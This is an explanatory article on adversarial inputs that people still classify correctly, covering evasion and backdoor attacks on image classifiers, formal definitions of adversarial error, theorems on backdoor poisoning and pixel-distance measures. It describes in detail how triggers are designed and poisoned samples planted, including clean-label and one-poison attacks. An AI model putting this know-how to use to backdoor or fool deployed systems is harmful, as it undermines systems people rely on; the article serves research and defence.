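# Human-invariant adversarial inputs: the condition that people still classify a triggered or perturbed input correctly

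## What human-invariance requires, and of which inputs

A human-invariant adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but people still classify it correctly. The term is uncommon, and researchers more often call the altered input "innocuous", "content-preserving" or "label-preserving", or say that its label is "consistent". They do not always mean the same thing by these words. The condition applies to two kinds of attack, evasion attacks and backdoor attacks, and the standard examples of both come from image classification.

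A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A neural network usually does this by computing a score for every label and returning the highest-scoring one. Suppose the photograph shows a stop sign with a small sticker on it. A driver still reads "stop", but the classifier in the car returns "speed limit". An attacker can cause this error in two ways.

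In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed a pattern of black and white stickers for a particular road-sign classifier and attached them to a real stop sign. The classifier gave their chosen wrong answer for every laboratory photograph and for 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car.

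In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data or the model so that the model errs when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present and behaves normally otherwise. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added altered copies of stop signs to a set of US traffic-sign photographs. Each copy had a small image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower pasted at the bottom of the sign, about the size of a Post-it note, and was labelled "speed limit". The detectors they trained on these mixtures classified more than 90% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of an untampered detector's. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Because the attacker creates the weakness,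 the attacker can choose the trigger, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had to search for stickers that exploited weaknesses the model already had.

Here the target label, the wrong answer the attacker wants, is "speed limit". Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines this as the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. Inputs from the target class are excluded because the model would label a real speed-limit sign with a Post-it note on it "speed limit" anyway. The rate doesn't measure whether people still classify the triggered inputs correctly. An attacker who covered every stop sign with a full-size picture of a speed-limit sign would score close to 100% just because the classifier can recognize speed-limit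 signs.

### Why a person's answer counts

If a person would change their answer along with the model, the model has made no error. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reflects this principle in its account of evasion attacks on images, where the model assigns the picture to the attacker's class but humans still recognise the original class.

Models can also fail in the opposite way. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered the class according to human labellers but left the model's answer the same. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples, where "invariance" refers to the model's answer rather than to human judgement. Some of the models had been proven to keep the same answer under any change of that size, which is why they misclassified the changed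 inputs. So even if a change is small by some metric, people may not read the input as before.

People also disagree with one another, so an experimenter needs a rule for deciding which label counts as the human answer. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with a strict rule. Attackers could submit any image, but an attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the image plainly showed a bird, or plainly a bicycle, and the model confidently gave the other answer. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, use a weaker rule, under which the label people choose most often must be the same before and after the change. They also require that the original image have exactly one correct label and that the model classify it correctly. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by submitting an unchanged image that the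 model already misclassifies, or by moving the model from one valid label to another.

If people's answers define the correct label, nothing can ever fool a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), which studies images that mislead hurried viewers as well as models, raises this objection and instead assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same. The choice of standard hardly matters for a stop sign in daylight, but it does matter for a disguise that deceives both a face-recognition camera and the guard beside it, because the guard's answer is wrong too. Formal work avoids the problem by using a function h*, the true labeller, which gives every input its correct label and stands in for human judgment.

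Human perception also matters because people who notice an attack may intervene. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which concerns infrared attacks on face recognition, gives the example of automatic border gates watched by officers, who would arrest anyone they noticed cheating. The attacker therefore has a reason to hide the alteration, but only where somebody is watching and would object. Whether people notice the alteration has no bearing on whether the model erred. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe viewers of a pirated boxing match who can see that the streamer has cropped the picture to evade a copyright filter. These viewers are on the streamer's side and only want to be able to follow the fight.

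### Three demands under similar names

These reasons lead to three different demands on an altered input.

A triggered or perturbed input is human-invariant if people still place it in its original, correct class. This is in one sense the weakest requirement on such inputs. The stop sign with the yellow Post-it note meets this requirement, although anyone can see the note.

A second possible requirement is that the change be indistinguishable, meaning that people cannot detect it even when they compare the altered input with the original. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an attacker adds a faint pattern. The pattern changes each pixel by less than 1/255 of its range, which is too little for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. Recent backdoor work still aims for something close to this. One goal of *FreqDoor* (2026), an attack on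 models that caption images and answer questions about them, is to make a triggered picture look as similar as possible to its clean counterpart.

Finally, an attacker may need the input to be non-suspicious, meaning that it seems ordinary to people, whether or not it resembles a particular original. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a pair of commodity reading glasses as a trigger. The model identified different people who wore them in front of the camera as the target person, but a different pair of glasses did not have this effect. The glasses are in full view but don't look suspicious. Eykholt and colleagues similarly shaped their stickers to look like graffiti, which most people expect to see on road signs and ignore.

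Only some of these demands imply others. If people cannot tell the altered input from the original, they have no reason to classify it differently, so an indistinguishable change keeps the label, provided they read the original correctly. It also leaves an ordinary-looking input looking ordinary. The reverse implications do not hold. The Post-it note keeps the label but is plainly visible, and the graffiti stickers keep the label and look ordinary, but people could tell the altered sign from the clean one by comparing them. Human-invariance and non-suspicion are independent. A bright sticker can leave a sign readable and still make a passer-by suspicious, while an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign, sent in place of the stop sign, arouses no suspicion but does not keep the label.

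The published terminology blurs these distinctions. NIST describes a trigger object that is "imperceptible or innocuous to humans", which joins two different requirements with "or". Fazlija and colleagues list label preservation and imperceptibility as separate conditions, but their imperceptibility condition is closer to non-suspicion. People rate how modified a picture looks, and the average rating must be close to the average for real pictures from the same source. They chose this standard because ImageNet, the photograph collection they used, contains old pictures with poor lighting and odd artefacts, and an altered image with the same flaws fits in even if it would not pass for a good photograph.

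"Stealthy" is the least reliable word. For Guo and colleagues, a backdoored model is stealthy at test time if it keeps its accuracy on clean inputs, whatever the trigger looks like. *CatBack* (2025), on backdoors in tabular data, reserves "imperceptible" for the trigger and uses "stealthy" for attacks that are hard to detect by any means, including automated defences, so an attack can be both perceptible and stealthy. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten backdoor attacks and found that those with faint triggers often left conspicuous traces inside the model. None of these senses concerns whether people still read the input correctly.

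### What the attacker is free to change

Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five "action spaces", or sets of moves an attacker may make, based on who picks the starting input and what the finished input must satisfy.

| Action space | Who picks the starting input | What the finished input must satisfy | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not the attacker | No person can detect the change | None that they found compelling |
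| Content-preserving perturbation | Not the attacker | The content is the same, however visible the change | The pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | A person takes it for a real input | A voicemail or advertisement that gives a voice assistant a covert command |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries some required content | Spam, or malware that must still run |
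| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Two of the demands, indistinguishability and non-suspicion, have their own rows. Human-invariance belongs with content preservation, but they don't match exactly because content can be more specific than a class label. If an attacker replaces a photograph of one person with a photograph of another, the content changes but the class stays the same for a classifier that only separates faces from cars, so it should give the same answer. For a classifier that identifies people, the two requirements coincide. The contest of Brown and colleagues falls under content-constrained input because an attacker could draw a bird from scratch, with no original to preserve, as long as all the judges saw a bird.

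The rows cannot be ranked from strict to lax. A spam message must deliver its advertisement but can look like spam to every human reader. Conversely, a banned visitor in disguise can get past guards who do not know the banned faces, as long as the guards see a real person with an uncovered face. The disguise can change the visitor's looks completely.

Gilmer and colleagues were writing about inputs to models that are already trained. An evasion attacker can tailor the change to one input and only has to keep that input readable, but a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger during training and then applies it to many inputs, some of them unseen at the time. Calling a trigger human-invariant therefore means that people still correctly classify all, or nearly all, of the triggered inputs from outside the target class that count toward the attack success rate. Gu and colleagues scaled their stickers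 to the size of each sign in the photograph, which helps keep distant signs legible. A patch of fixed size could leave a large sign readable but cover a small one.

### Two moments when someone may look

People can notice an evasion attack only when the altered input reaches the model. They may have a second chance to notice a backdoor attack, because the attacker usually puts the trigger pattern into training samples as well as into the inputs at the time of use.

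Whether anyone checks the training data depends on who does the training. If the user hires an outside firm and the firm is the attacker, as Gu and colleagues assumed, the user sees only the finished model and the inputs given to it, not the mislabelled stop signs used in training. If the attacker instead slips samples into a collection that somebody else assembles, that person can inspect them and notice the wrong labels. A stop sign with a Post-it note on it is still recognisable as a stop sign, but its label is "speed limit". Guo and colleagues expect a trainer who checks to spot such samples easily, unless they make up a very small part of the data. Attackers usually get around this with a label-consistent attack, also called a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned sample (an input and its label, placed in the training data by the attacker) looks correctly labelled to a person.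 To do this, the attacker alters pictures that already belong to the target class.

An attack can meet different requirements in training and in use. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) made poisoned pictures that look like ordinary members of the target class and contain no visible trigger. They adjusted each picture, within a small limit per pixel, until its representation inside the network resembled that of a triggered picture from another class. The trigger appeared only at the time of use, as a coloured patch on less than 2% of the image, and they did not try to hide it. They think an attacker at that point cares more about applying the trigger easily than about its visibility. In several of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured, the changes were also fainter in the training samples than in the triggered inputs. An evaluator can therefore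 reach opposite verdicts on the same attack depending on which of the two they examine.

### What each demand rules out

A trigger can be plainly visible and still meet the human-invariance condition, provided it leaves enough of the object for people to read. Whether it does depends on its size and position together. A small yellow square at the foot of a stop sign easily meets the condition, but it may not if it is enlarged until it hides the lettering and most of the outline. Even a small mark can fail if it is in the wrong place, as when one short stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues put the trigger, which in one version was a single bright pixel, in the bottom right corner. That corner was always dark in the clean images, so it held no part of the digit.

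Indistinguishability excludes even that pixel if a viewer with both pictures can find it. It limits how strong the change is at each point, but the change can cover any area. Guo and colleagues describe an almost invisible trigger that slightly warps the entire image. On physical objects, the change must also be strong enough for the camera to register, which Eykholt and colleagues gave as a reason for choosing stickers that are visible but inconspicuous.

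Non-suspicion allows large and obvious triggers if the setting accounts for them, so it is the hardest of the three to state as a limit on size or position. For example, reading glasses are ordinary on a face but would be odd on a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues similarly say that whether a short burst of unintelligible noise is more suspicious than an almost clean recording depends on where the device is.

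## Formal definitions and what can be proved from them

In formal work, the model is a function h that maps an input x to a label, and h* is the function that gives the correct label. If x′ is the altered input, there are four labels to compare: the model's labels before and after the change, h(x) and h(x′), and the correct labels, h*(x) and h*(x′). Definitions of a successful evasion attack differ in which of these they compare, and only some require that the label people would give stays the same.

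### Evasion: which labels to compare

Early papers mostly called x′ adversarial if it was close to x and the model's answer changed. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, objected that this leaves out the human observer. They added an "oracle", the process that generates the correct labels for a task, such as a group of human annotators. By their definition, an adversarial example changes the model's answer, so h(x′) ≠ h(x), but not the oracle's, so h*(x′) = h*(x). The two inputs must also be close in the features the oracle uses to decide. Someone reading a handwritten digit ignores the background, so even a large change to the background counts as small.

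Human-invariance is the condition h*(x′) = h*(x). Wang and colleagues also require x′ to be similar to x, which brings their definition closer to indistinguishability, and they have in mind changes that an observer would hardly notice. They point out that in most earlier work, researchers had left out the label condition and implicitly assumed that inputs so close together share a label.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) use a "base classifier" in the same role and give the human visual system as their example. Their attacker adds a change δ no larger than the perturbation budget ε. The change is adversarial if the model was right at first, h(x) = h*(x); the correct label stays the same, h*(x + δ) = h*(x); and the model now gives a different answer, h(x + δ) ≠ h*(x). If the model had misclassified x to begin with, they treat that as an ordinary error.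 Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't require the model to be right at first, so a model that misclassified x and then classified x′ correctly would satisfy it.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what they compare with the model's answer on the altered input, h(x′). A prediction-change definition compares it with the model's answer on the original input, h(x). A corrupted-instance definition compares it with the correct label of the original, h*(x), on the view that the model should recover what the input was before it was corrupted. An error-region definition compares it with the correct label of the altered input, h*(x′). The attacker tries to push x into the error region, which is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong. In all three definitions, x′ must lie within a set distance of x.

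The definitions give different results when a small edit changes the correct label. For example, closing the two open curves of a handwritten 3 with a few pixels can make people read it as an 8. (Tramèr and colleagues made the reverse edit. They grouped the pixels that differed between an 8 and a similar 3 into clusters, then applied some of the clusters to the 8 until people read it as a 3.) Suppose the edit is small enough for every definition and the model classified the original correctly, so that h(x) = h*(x) = 3 and h*(x′) = 8. One model outputs 8 after the edit, and another still outputs 3.

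| Definition | Condition on the labels | Model answers 8 | Model still answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Attack | No attack |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ h*(x) | Attack | No attack |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ h*(x′) | No attack | Attack |
| Oracle (Wang and colleagues) | h(x′) ≠ h(x) and h*(x′) = h*(x) | No attack | No attack |
| Base classifier (Suggala and colleagues) | h(x) = h*(x), h*(x′) = h*(x) and h(x′) ≠ h*(x) | No attack | No attack |

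When an edit turns a 3 into an image that people read as an 8, a model that answers 8 is right, yet it counts as fooled under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. A model that still answers 3 is wrong, but it does not count as fooled under those definitions. Tramèr and colleagues studied this invariance-based kind of error. The error-region definition classifies both models correctly, but it does not require human-invariance, since it includes the second model's error even though people changed their answer. The oracle and base-classifier definitions exclude both cases because the edit changed the correct label, so they are the two that match the idea of a human-invariant adversarial input.

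If the edited digit had still looked like a 3 and the model had answered 8, all five definitions would have counted it as an attack. Diochnos and colleagues' three definitions coincide when the model is correct on the original inputs and nearby inputs share a correct label, which they call "truth proximity". They prefer the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the model has misclassified x′. Under the other two, a model that always agrees with h* can look easy to attack although it never errs.

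They also describe the definition of Suggala and colleagues as a hybrid in which h(x′) must differ from both h*(x) and h*(x′). This is accurate with two classes, because if h(x′) differs from both correct labels, those labels must be the same. It is inaccurate with ten digits, because a model that answered 5 for the 3 edited into an 8 would be wrong by either label and so meet the hybrid condition, although people no longer see a 3. Suggala and colleagues worked with two classes, but their explicit condition h*(x + δ) = h*(x) would exclude this case.

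The choice of definition can greatly change how robust a model appears. Diochnos and colleagues calculated robustness for rules that answer yes only if certain bits in a string are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the model has learned a rule that checks 40. An attacker must flip about 20 bits on average to change the model's answer (the prediction-change measure), but at most 5 to reach an input that the model gets wrong (the error-region measure). The model therefore looks at least four times as robust by the first measure. The second attack needs so few flips because setting the true rule's 4 bits to 1 makes the correct answer yes, while the model usually still answers no because some of the other bits it checks are 0. This attack changes the correct answer, so an attacker who has to keep the label can't use it.

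### What the label condition changes in a proof

Some theoretical work had suggested that a classifier cannot be both accurate and robust to small changes in its input. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conflict to the usual definition of adversarial error, which does not require a changed input to keep its correct label. If two inputs within ε of each other have different correct labels, an accurate model must change its answer between them, and the usual definition counts that change as an error. Suggala and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears if adversarial error includes only changes that keep the correct label. Every classifier that minimises ordinary error plus a chosen multiple of adversarial error is then Bayes optimal, meaning it always gives the more probable label, so no classifier has a lower error rate.

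Their theorem assumes that the learner can choose any function and that the base classifier is Bayes optimal. They consider the second assumption reasonable because people often supply the labels. If human judgement differs from the most probable label, the conflict returns, because reducing ordinary error means matching the data while reducing adversarial error means matching human judgement. Without the label condition, their proof works only if the correct label never changes within ε of a data point, which is not true of the 3 edited into an 8.

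Wang and colleagues looked for conditions under which a model resists every adversarial example, as they define the term. They concluded that a single unnecessary feature, one that the model uses and the oracle ignores, can be enough to make the model vulnerable, because an attacker can change that feature without affecting the oracle's judgement. A backdoor attacker can train the model to use such a feature.

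### Backdoors: patch functions and consistency

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, represent a backdoor trigger as a patch function that turns any input x into its triggered version, patch(x). They write that a trigger "need not be imperceptible" but "should be innocuous", by which they mean that it does not change the true label. If h* is the function that gives the true label, a patch function is fully consistent with h* when h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for every input x. It is 1−β consistent when this equality holds with probability 1−β for an input drawn at random from the clean data. Even with β = 0, 1−β consistency is weaker than full consistency, because the patch may still change the label of inputs that never occur in clean data.

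In Manoj and Blum's two-class setting, the probability covers inputs of both classes, and the rarer class may make up as little as 2% of the data. If the attacker wants the model to misclassify that class, a patch could change the true label of every input in it and still be 98% consistent. Their theorems avoid this problem by assuming β = 0.

An example with three numbers shows what a consistent trigger can do. Let x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), where x₁ is nonzero and lies between −1 and 1. The true label, h*(x), is the sign of x₁. On all clean data x₃ = 0, just as one corner of the digit images was always dark in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The attacker wants the model to classify negative inputs as positive, and the trigger adds 1 to x₃. This trigger is fully consistent because h* does not depend on x₃.

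Suppose the learned weights are (1, 0, 2), so the model computes the score x₁ + 2x₃ and returns its sign. On clean inputs x₃ is 0, so the score is x₁ and every answer is correct. On triggered inputs the score is x₁ + 2, which is at least 1, so every answer is positive and the attack success rate is 100%. For example, the clean input (−0.7, 0.4, 0) scores −0.7, and its triggered version (−0.7, 0.4, 1) scores 1.3.

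A patch that adds 1.5 to x₁ instead turns (−0.7, 0.4, 0) into (0.8, 0.4, 0), which both the model and h* classify as positive. The patch moves every negative input across zero, so the attack success rate is again 100%, as it would be for an uncompromised model with weights (1, 0, 0). This is like covering a stop sign with a full-size picture of a speed-limit sign. If half of the clean inputs are negative, the patch is only 50% consistent.

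Consistency does not limit how large or visible a trigger is. Adding 1,000 to x₃ would also be fully consistent, since h* depends only on x₁. The definition does not require the poisoned samples to look correctly labelled either, and in Manoj and Blum's attack they never do. The attacker takes random inputs from outside the target class, applies the trigger and gives them the target label. That label is wrong because the trigger does not change their true class.

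### Why a learner picks up the trigger

Manoj and Blum assume that the learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means it picks a function with the fewest errors on the training data from a fixed class. In the example, the correct weights (1, 0, 0) get every poisoned sample wrong, while (1, 0, 2) fit both the clean and the poisoned samples. A single poisoned sample might not be enough. If the attacker supplied only (−0.3, 0.4, 1) with a positive label, the learner could choose (1, 0, 0.4), which fits that sample but flips only triggered inputs whose x₁ is above −0.4.

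With more samples, weights that fit all of them must also work on nearly all other triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum proved that, with probability at least 1−δ, the attack fails on at most a fraction ε_adv of these inputs if the number of poisoned samples is some constant times (V + log(1/δ))/ε_adv. V is the VC dimension of the function class, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The required number of poisoned samples does not depend on the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny fraction of a large training set.

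This result assumes that the clean data leave some feature unused, that h* does not depend on that feature, and that the learner is not biased against using it. In the linear case, inputs have d coordinates, but the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace with s < d. In the example, d = 3 and s = 2 because clean inputs vary only in x₁ and x₂.

An attacker who does not know which directions are unused can often pick one at random. Manoj (2025) explains in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* that this works because a random vector in a high-dimensional space usually has only a small component in any fixed subspace of much lower dimension. For a vector of length 1, that component typically has a length of about √(s/d), where s is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the whole space. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, the length is about 0.1.

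The label stays the same if the part of the random vector inside the subspace is shorter than the margin γ, the smallest distance between a clean input and the boundary where h* changes its answer. The rest of the vector lies in unused directions and acts as the trigger. Manoj and Blum showed that both things happen with high probability once d is at least a constant times s·log(s/δ)/γ². The theorem therefore requires a positive margin and far more dimensions than the data use, and it again assumes that h* ignores the unused directions. In an image, such a trigger would be a fixed pattern of static over all the pixels, which people might well see.

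### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum defined memorization capacity to find out when a backdoor is possible. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a learner could label arbitrarily while still agreeing with h* on clean data with probability 1. In the example, the learner can label all the triggered negative inputs positive by giving x₃ a large weight, or negative by giving it none, without changing its labels on clean data. The capacity is therefore at least 1. For linear models in general, it is at least d − s.

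For backdoors, capacity is measured over the sets of inputs that a patch can produce from inputs outside the target class while preserving their correct labels. A successful attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once, each with its own target label. Capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension.

Manoj and Blum give a case in which the capacity is 0. The clean data fill a solid convex region, every input must stay inside that region, and both h* and the model are linear. A linear model that is right on practically all of the data must then agree with h* throughout the region, so the attacker cannot add a backdoor.

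However, data that cover the whole space do not always give this protection. Let inputs be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, let h* switch between negative and positive once, and let the learner use functions with up to five switches. Matching h* uses one switch and each isolated point with its own label uses two, so the learner can memorize two points. This does not affect its accuracy, because a single point has probability 0. An attacker could use a patch that replaces every number h* labels negative with one particular such number. The patch keeps the class but discards everything else about the input.

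The impossibility result depends on the patch being consistent, meaning that it doesn't change an input's true class. If triggered inputs keep their true class and fall where clean data also occur, a model that gives them the target label must make errors on clean data, which the attacker must avoid. If the patch could change the class, triggered inputs could fall among members of the target class. Every accurate model would then assign them the target label, and the attack would count as successful even in the convex region where no backdoor is possible.

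### When the learner can tell that something is wrong

A learner with stricter requirements can sometimes detect the poisoning. Manoj and Blum considered a linear learner trained to score every positive sample at least 1 and every negative sample at most −1, using a weight vector w of length at most 1/γ. They limited the attacker to triggers of length at most γ. Given enough clean and poisoned samples, no permitted weights fit them all, so the training error stays above zero.

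Suppose some w did fit everything. Then some negative input x would score −1 or less, while patch(x) would score 1 or more, so the trigger must raise the score by at least 2. A trigger can raise the score by at most its own length times the length of w. Since the length of w is at most 1/γ, the trigger must be at least 2γ long, which is twice what the attacker may use, so no such w exists.

In the three-number example, suppose also that the smallest distance of x₁ from zero is 0.5 and that x₂ does not help tell the classes apart. Then γ = 0.5, and the length of w is capped at 2. An input with x₁ = 0.5 reaches a score of 1 only if the weight on x₁ is 2, so the weight on x₃ must be zero. The result depends on the cap, so the learner has to know γ or guess it well. Even then, the learner can detect only that the data do not fit, and cannot tell which samples are poisoned.

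Manoj and Blum proved a broader result for adversarial training, in which the learner minimises its error under the worst permitted patch. Either the training error stays high and the learner rejects the data, or the learner obtains a model that hardly any permitted patch can fool. In a small trial on handwritten digits, the training error rose with the share of poisoned samples. The theorem assumes that the learner can carry out this minimisation and that the resulting class of error functions has a finite VC dimension. It also assumes that the learner is given the set of patches that keep the true label. For a task that people judge, this would mean specifying in advance every alteration that still lets people classify the input correctly. In practice, researchers usually substitute a limit on the distance between the original and altered inputs.

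### The one-poison theorem

Manoj and Blum's bound can require a large number of poisoned samples. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one can be enough. Their attacker does not see the clean data, but knows the number of samples n, the maximum input length R, the training method and a bound B on the size of the model's scores. The attacker draws a random direction, places a single sample x_p at distance r along it, and labels that sample positive. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker adds B·x_p to an input.

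For linear classifiers, the theorem covers a learner that penalises both scores below 1 on the correct side and long weight vectors, with a constant C setting the balance between the two penalties. The best weights for this learner are a sum of training samples, each multiplied by its label and by a factor of at most C. If the poisoned sample still scored below 1, it would enter the sum with the full factor C and add C·r² to its own score. Let τ be a bound on the cosine of the angle between x_p and any clean sample, which is small in high dimensions because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the data. The clean samples can then lower the poisoned sample's score by at most C·n·τ·R·r. Once r exceeds ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)), the score must be more than 1, which contradicts the assumption. The poisoned sample therefore scores at least 1, and adding it B times to any input raises that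 input's score by at least B. Since no clean input scores below −B, every triggered input scores 0 or more, which counts as positive.

Peinemann and colleagues use fewer samples than Manoj and Blum by making one sample very long and relying on a particular learner. They also drop the consistency condition. Their attacker has to make the model give triggered inputs the target label and preserve the model's performance on clean data, but neither requirement involves h*.

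The trigger still leaves the label unchanged in the special case where the poisoned sample lies along a direction in which clean data have no component and h* does not depend on that direction. The trigger is then consistent for the same reason as in the three-number example. The sample needs a length only slightly over 1/√C, and the poisoned linear model gives the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one.

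The theorem does not guarantee this for a random direction. The length r must exceed nτR, so with 1,000 clean samples and τ = 0.1, the poisoned sample is more than 100 times as long as the longest permitted input, and the trigger is B times longer still. A random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the one that separates the true classes. With a trigger this long, even a slight deviation from perpendicular can move an input across the true boundary, as adding 1.5 to x₁ did.

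Much shorter triggers worked in their experiments, where one poisoned sample made the models give the target label to every triggered test input. For a collection of spam and ordinary emails, both the poisoned sample and the trigger were no longer than the longest clean input. For small colour photographs of vehicles and animals, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean input. Static of this strength would probably hide the vehicle, but Peinemann and colleagues did not test what people could still recognise or address whether a defender could spot the poisoned sample. Their extension to neural networks, which needs very wide layers whose weights stay near their starting values, also has no condition on the true label.

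### Limits of the true labeller

All of these results treat the correct label as the output of one function. Wang and colleagues state that their oracle is noise-free and leave noisy oracles to future work. But in experiments, people disagree about how to label altered images. Tramèr and colleagues accepted a label if more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on it.

The rule affects which triggers are consistent. Suppose 99 people in 100 read a clean sign as "stop" and 55 in 100 still do so after an attacker adds a sticker. If h* returns the most common answer, the label is unchanged, although at least 44 people have changed their answers. Under the 70% rule, the altered sign has no label. 1−β does not measure this disagreement, because it is a share of inputs, each of which already has a single correct label. Diochnos and colleagues raise a related difficulty with images made to confuse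 hurried viewers, to which "I do not know" is a very plausible answer. They compare this answer to models of learning in which a teacher may decline to answer.

Triggered inputs raise a further problem because most of them never occur in clean data. People can often label them anyway, as with a stop sign that has a Post-it note on it. Tramèr and colleagues assume that humans agree on labels for many inputs outside the data that researchers train and test on. For inputs that nobody can label, they let the true labeller return a "garbage class", written ⊥. A patch that blacks out the whole sign is then inconsistent, since it changes the true label from "stop" to ⊥. But under the error-region definition, the same patch would count as a successful attack on any model that always outputs a sign, because its output can never equal ⊥. Manoj and Blum's h* has only two possible outputs, so it labels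 even an unreadable input positive or negative.

Clean data does not determine the correct labels for triggered inputs. In the three-number example, sign(x₁) and sign(x₁ + 2x₃) agree on every clean input. If sign(x₁) is the true labeller, the model with weights (1, 0, 2) has a backdoor. If sign(x₁ + 2x₃) is the true labeller, that model is correct on every input, and the trigger changes the correct label from negative to positive. An experimenter would have to ask people to classify triggered inputs to find out which labeller is the true one.

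## Distances and similarity scores used in place of a human viewer

Asking people is slow, so most researchers instead measure the distance between the altered input and the original. If the distance is small, they assume that people will see the same thing in both.

The distance then stands in for the condition h*(x′) = h*(x). In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) objects that this substitute is too narrow because it excludes blur and other visible changes that keep the class. It can also be too broad, because it can allow changes that alter the class, such as the 3 edited into an 8.

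Researchers use a computed distance in place of a human viewer mainly for practical reasons. A typical attack program changes the picture in many small steps, checking after each one whether the picture is still within the permitted distance and moving it back if not. Adversarial training repeats this search throughout the training data. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines d*(x₁, x₂) as how different two images look to people, and ε* as the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart, which may vary from image to image. Because a program cannot easily compute d* or use it to work out which pixels to change next, the paper replaces it with a distance that a computer can calculate.

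Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks by pixel distances. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that these distances match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

### Pixel distances

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. If δᵢ is the change in the i-th number, the p-norm distance between the original and the altered image is

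Lp = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

Different values of p give different weight to the area of a change and to its strength.

L0 counts how many entries changed. Some researchers count pixels, and others count the separate colour values. A limit on L0 rules out noise, warps and colour filters, which change nearly every pixel, but an attacker can still change the permitted pixels by any amount.

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, so one large change counts for more than many small ones with the same total. L∞ is the largest single change. A limit on L∞ rules out bright patches and stickers, however small, but permits a faint change to the whole image.

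A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 pixels and therefore 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. One attacker pastes in a 3×3 patch, which changes the 27 values of its 9 pixels by 0.55 each. Another adds noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255, or about 0.03. The L2 distance from the original image is 0.55 × √27 ≈ 2.9 for the patch and 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7 for the noise.

| Distance | 3×3 patch | Noise of 8/255 |
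|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 9 | 1,024 |
| L1 | 14.9 | 96.4 |
| L2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| L∞ | 0.55 | 0.03 |

A real patch changes some values more than others, so if the changes only average 0.55, L∞ is higher than that.

Which attack is allowed depends on the distance and the budget. An L∞ budget of 8/255, which Laidlaw and colleagues used for images of this size, allows the noise but not the patch. An L0 budget of 9 pixels allows the patch but not the noise. An L2 budget of 2 allows only the noise, and an L2 budget of 3 allows both.

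Image size also affects which changes fit within an L2 budget. On a 64×64 image, the same noise has an L2 of about 3.5, while the patch stays at 2.9. The budget of 3 therefore allows the patch but excludes the noise, although neither attacker has changed any value more than before.

None of these four distances depends on where the patch is. They stay the same if the attacker moves it from an empty corner onto the one stroke that separates two digits, as long as the 27 values change by the same amounts.

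### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers also use similarity scores from image processing. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which restates L2 on another scale. The mean squared error (MSE) is L2² divided by the number of values in the image. For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE),

in decibels. A higher PSNR means that the images are more alike, and for identical images it is infinite. The patch above has a PSNR of about 25.8 decibels and the noise about 30.1. Because MSE is an average over the whole image, a patch of fixed size scores better on a larger image, while noise of fixed strength scores the same at any size.

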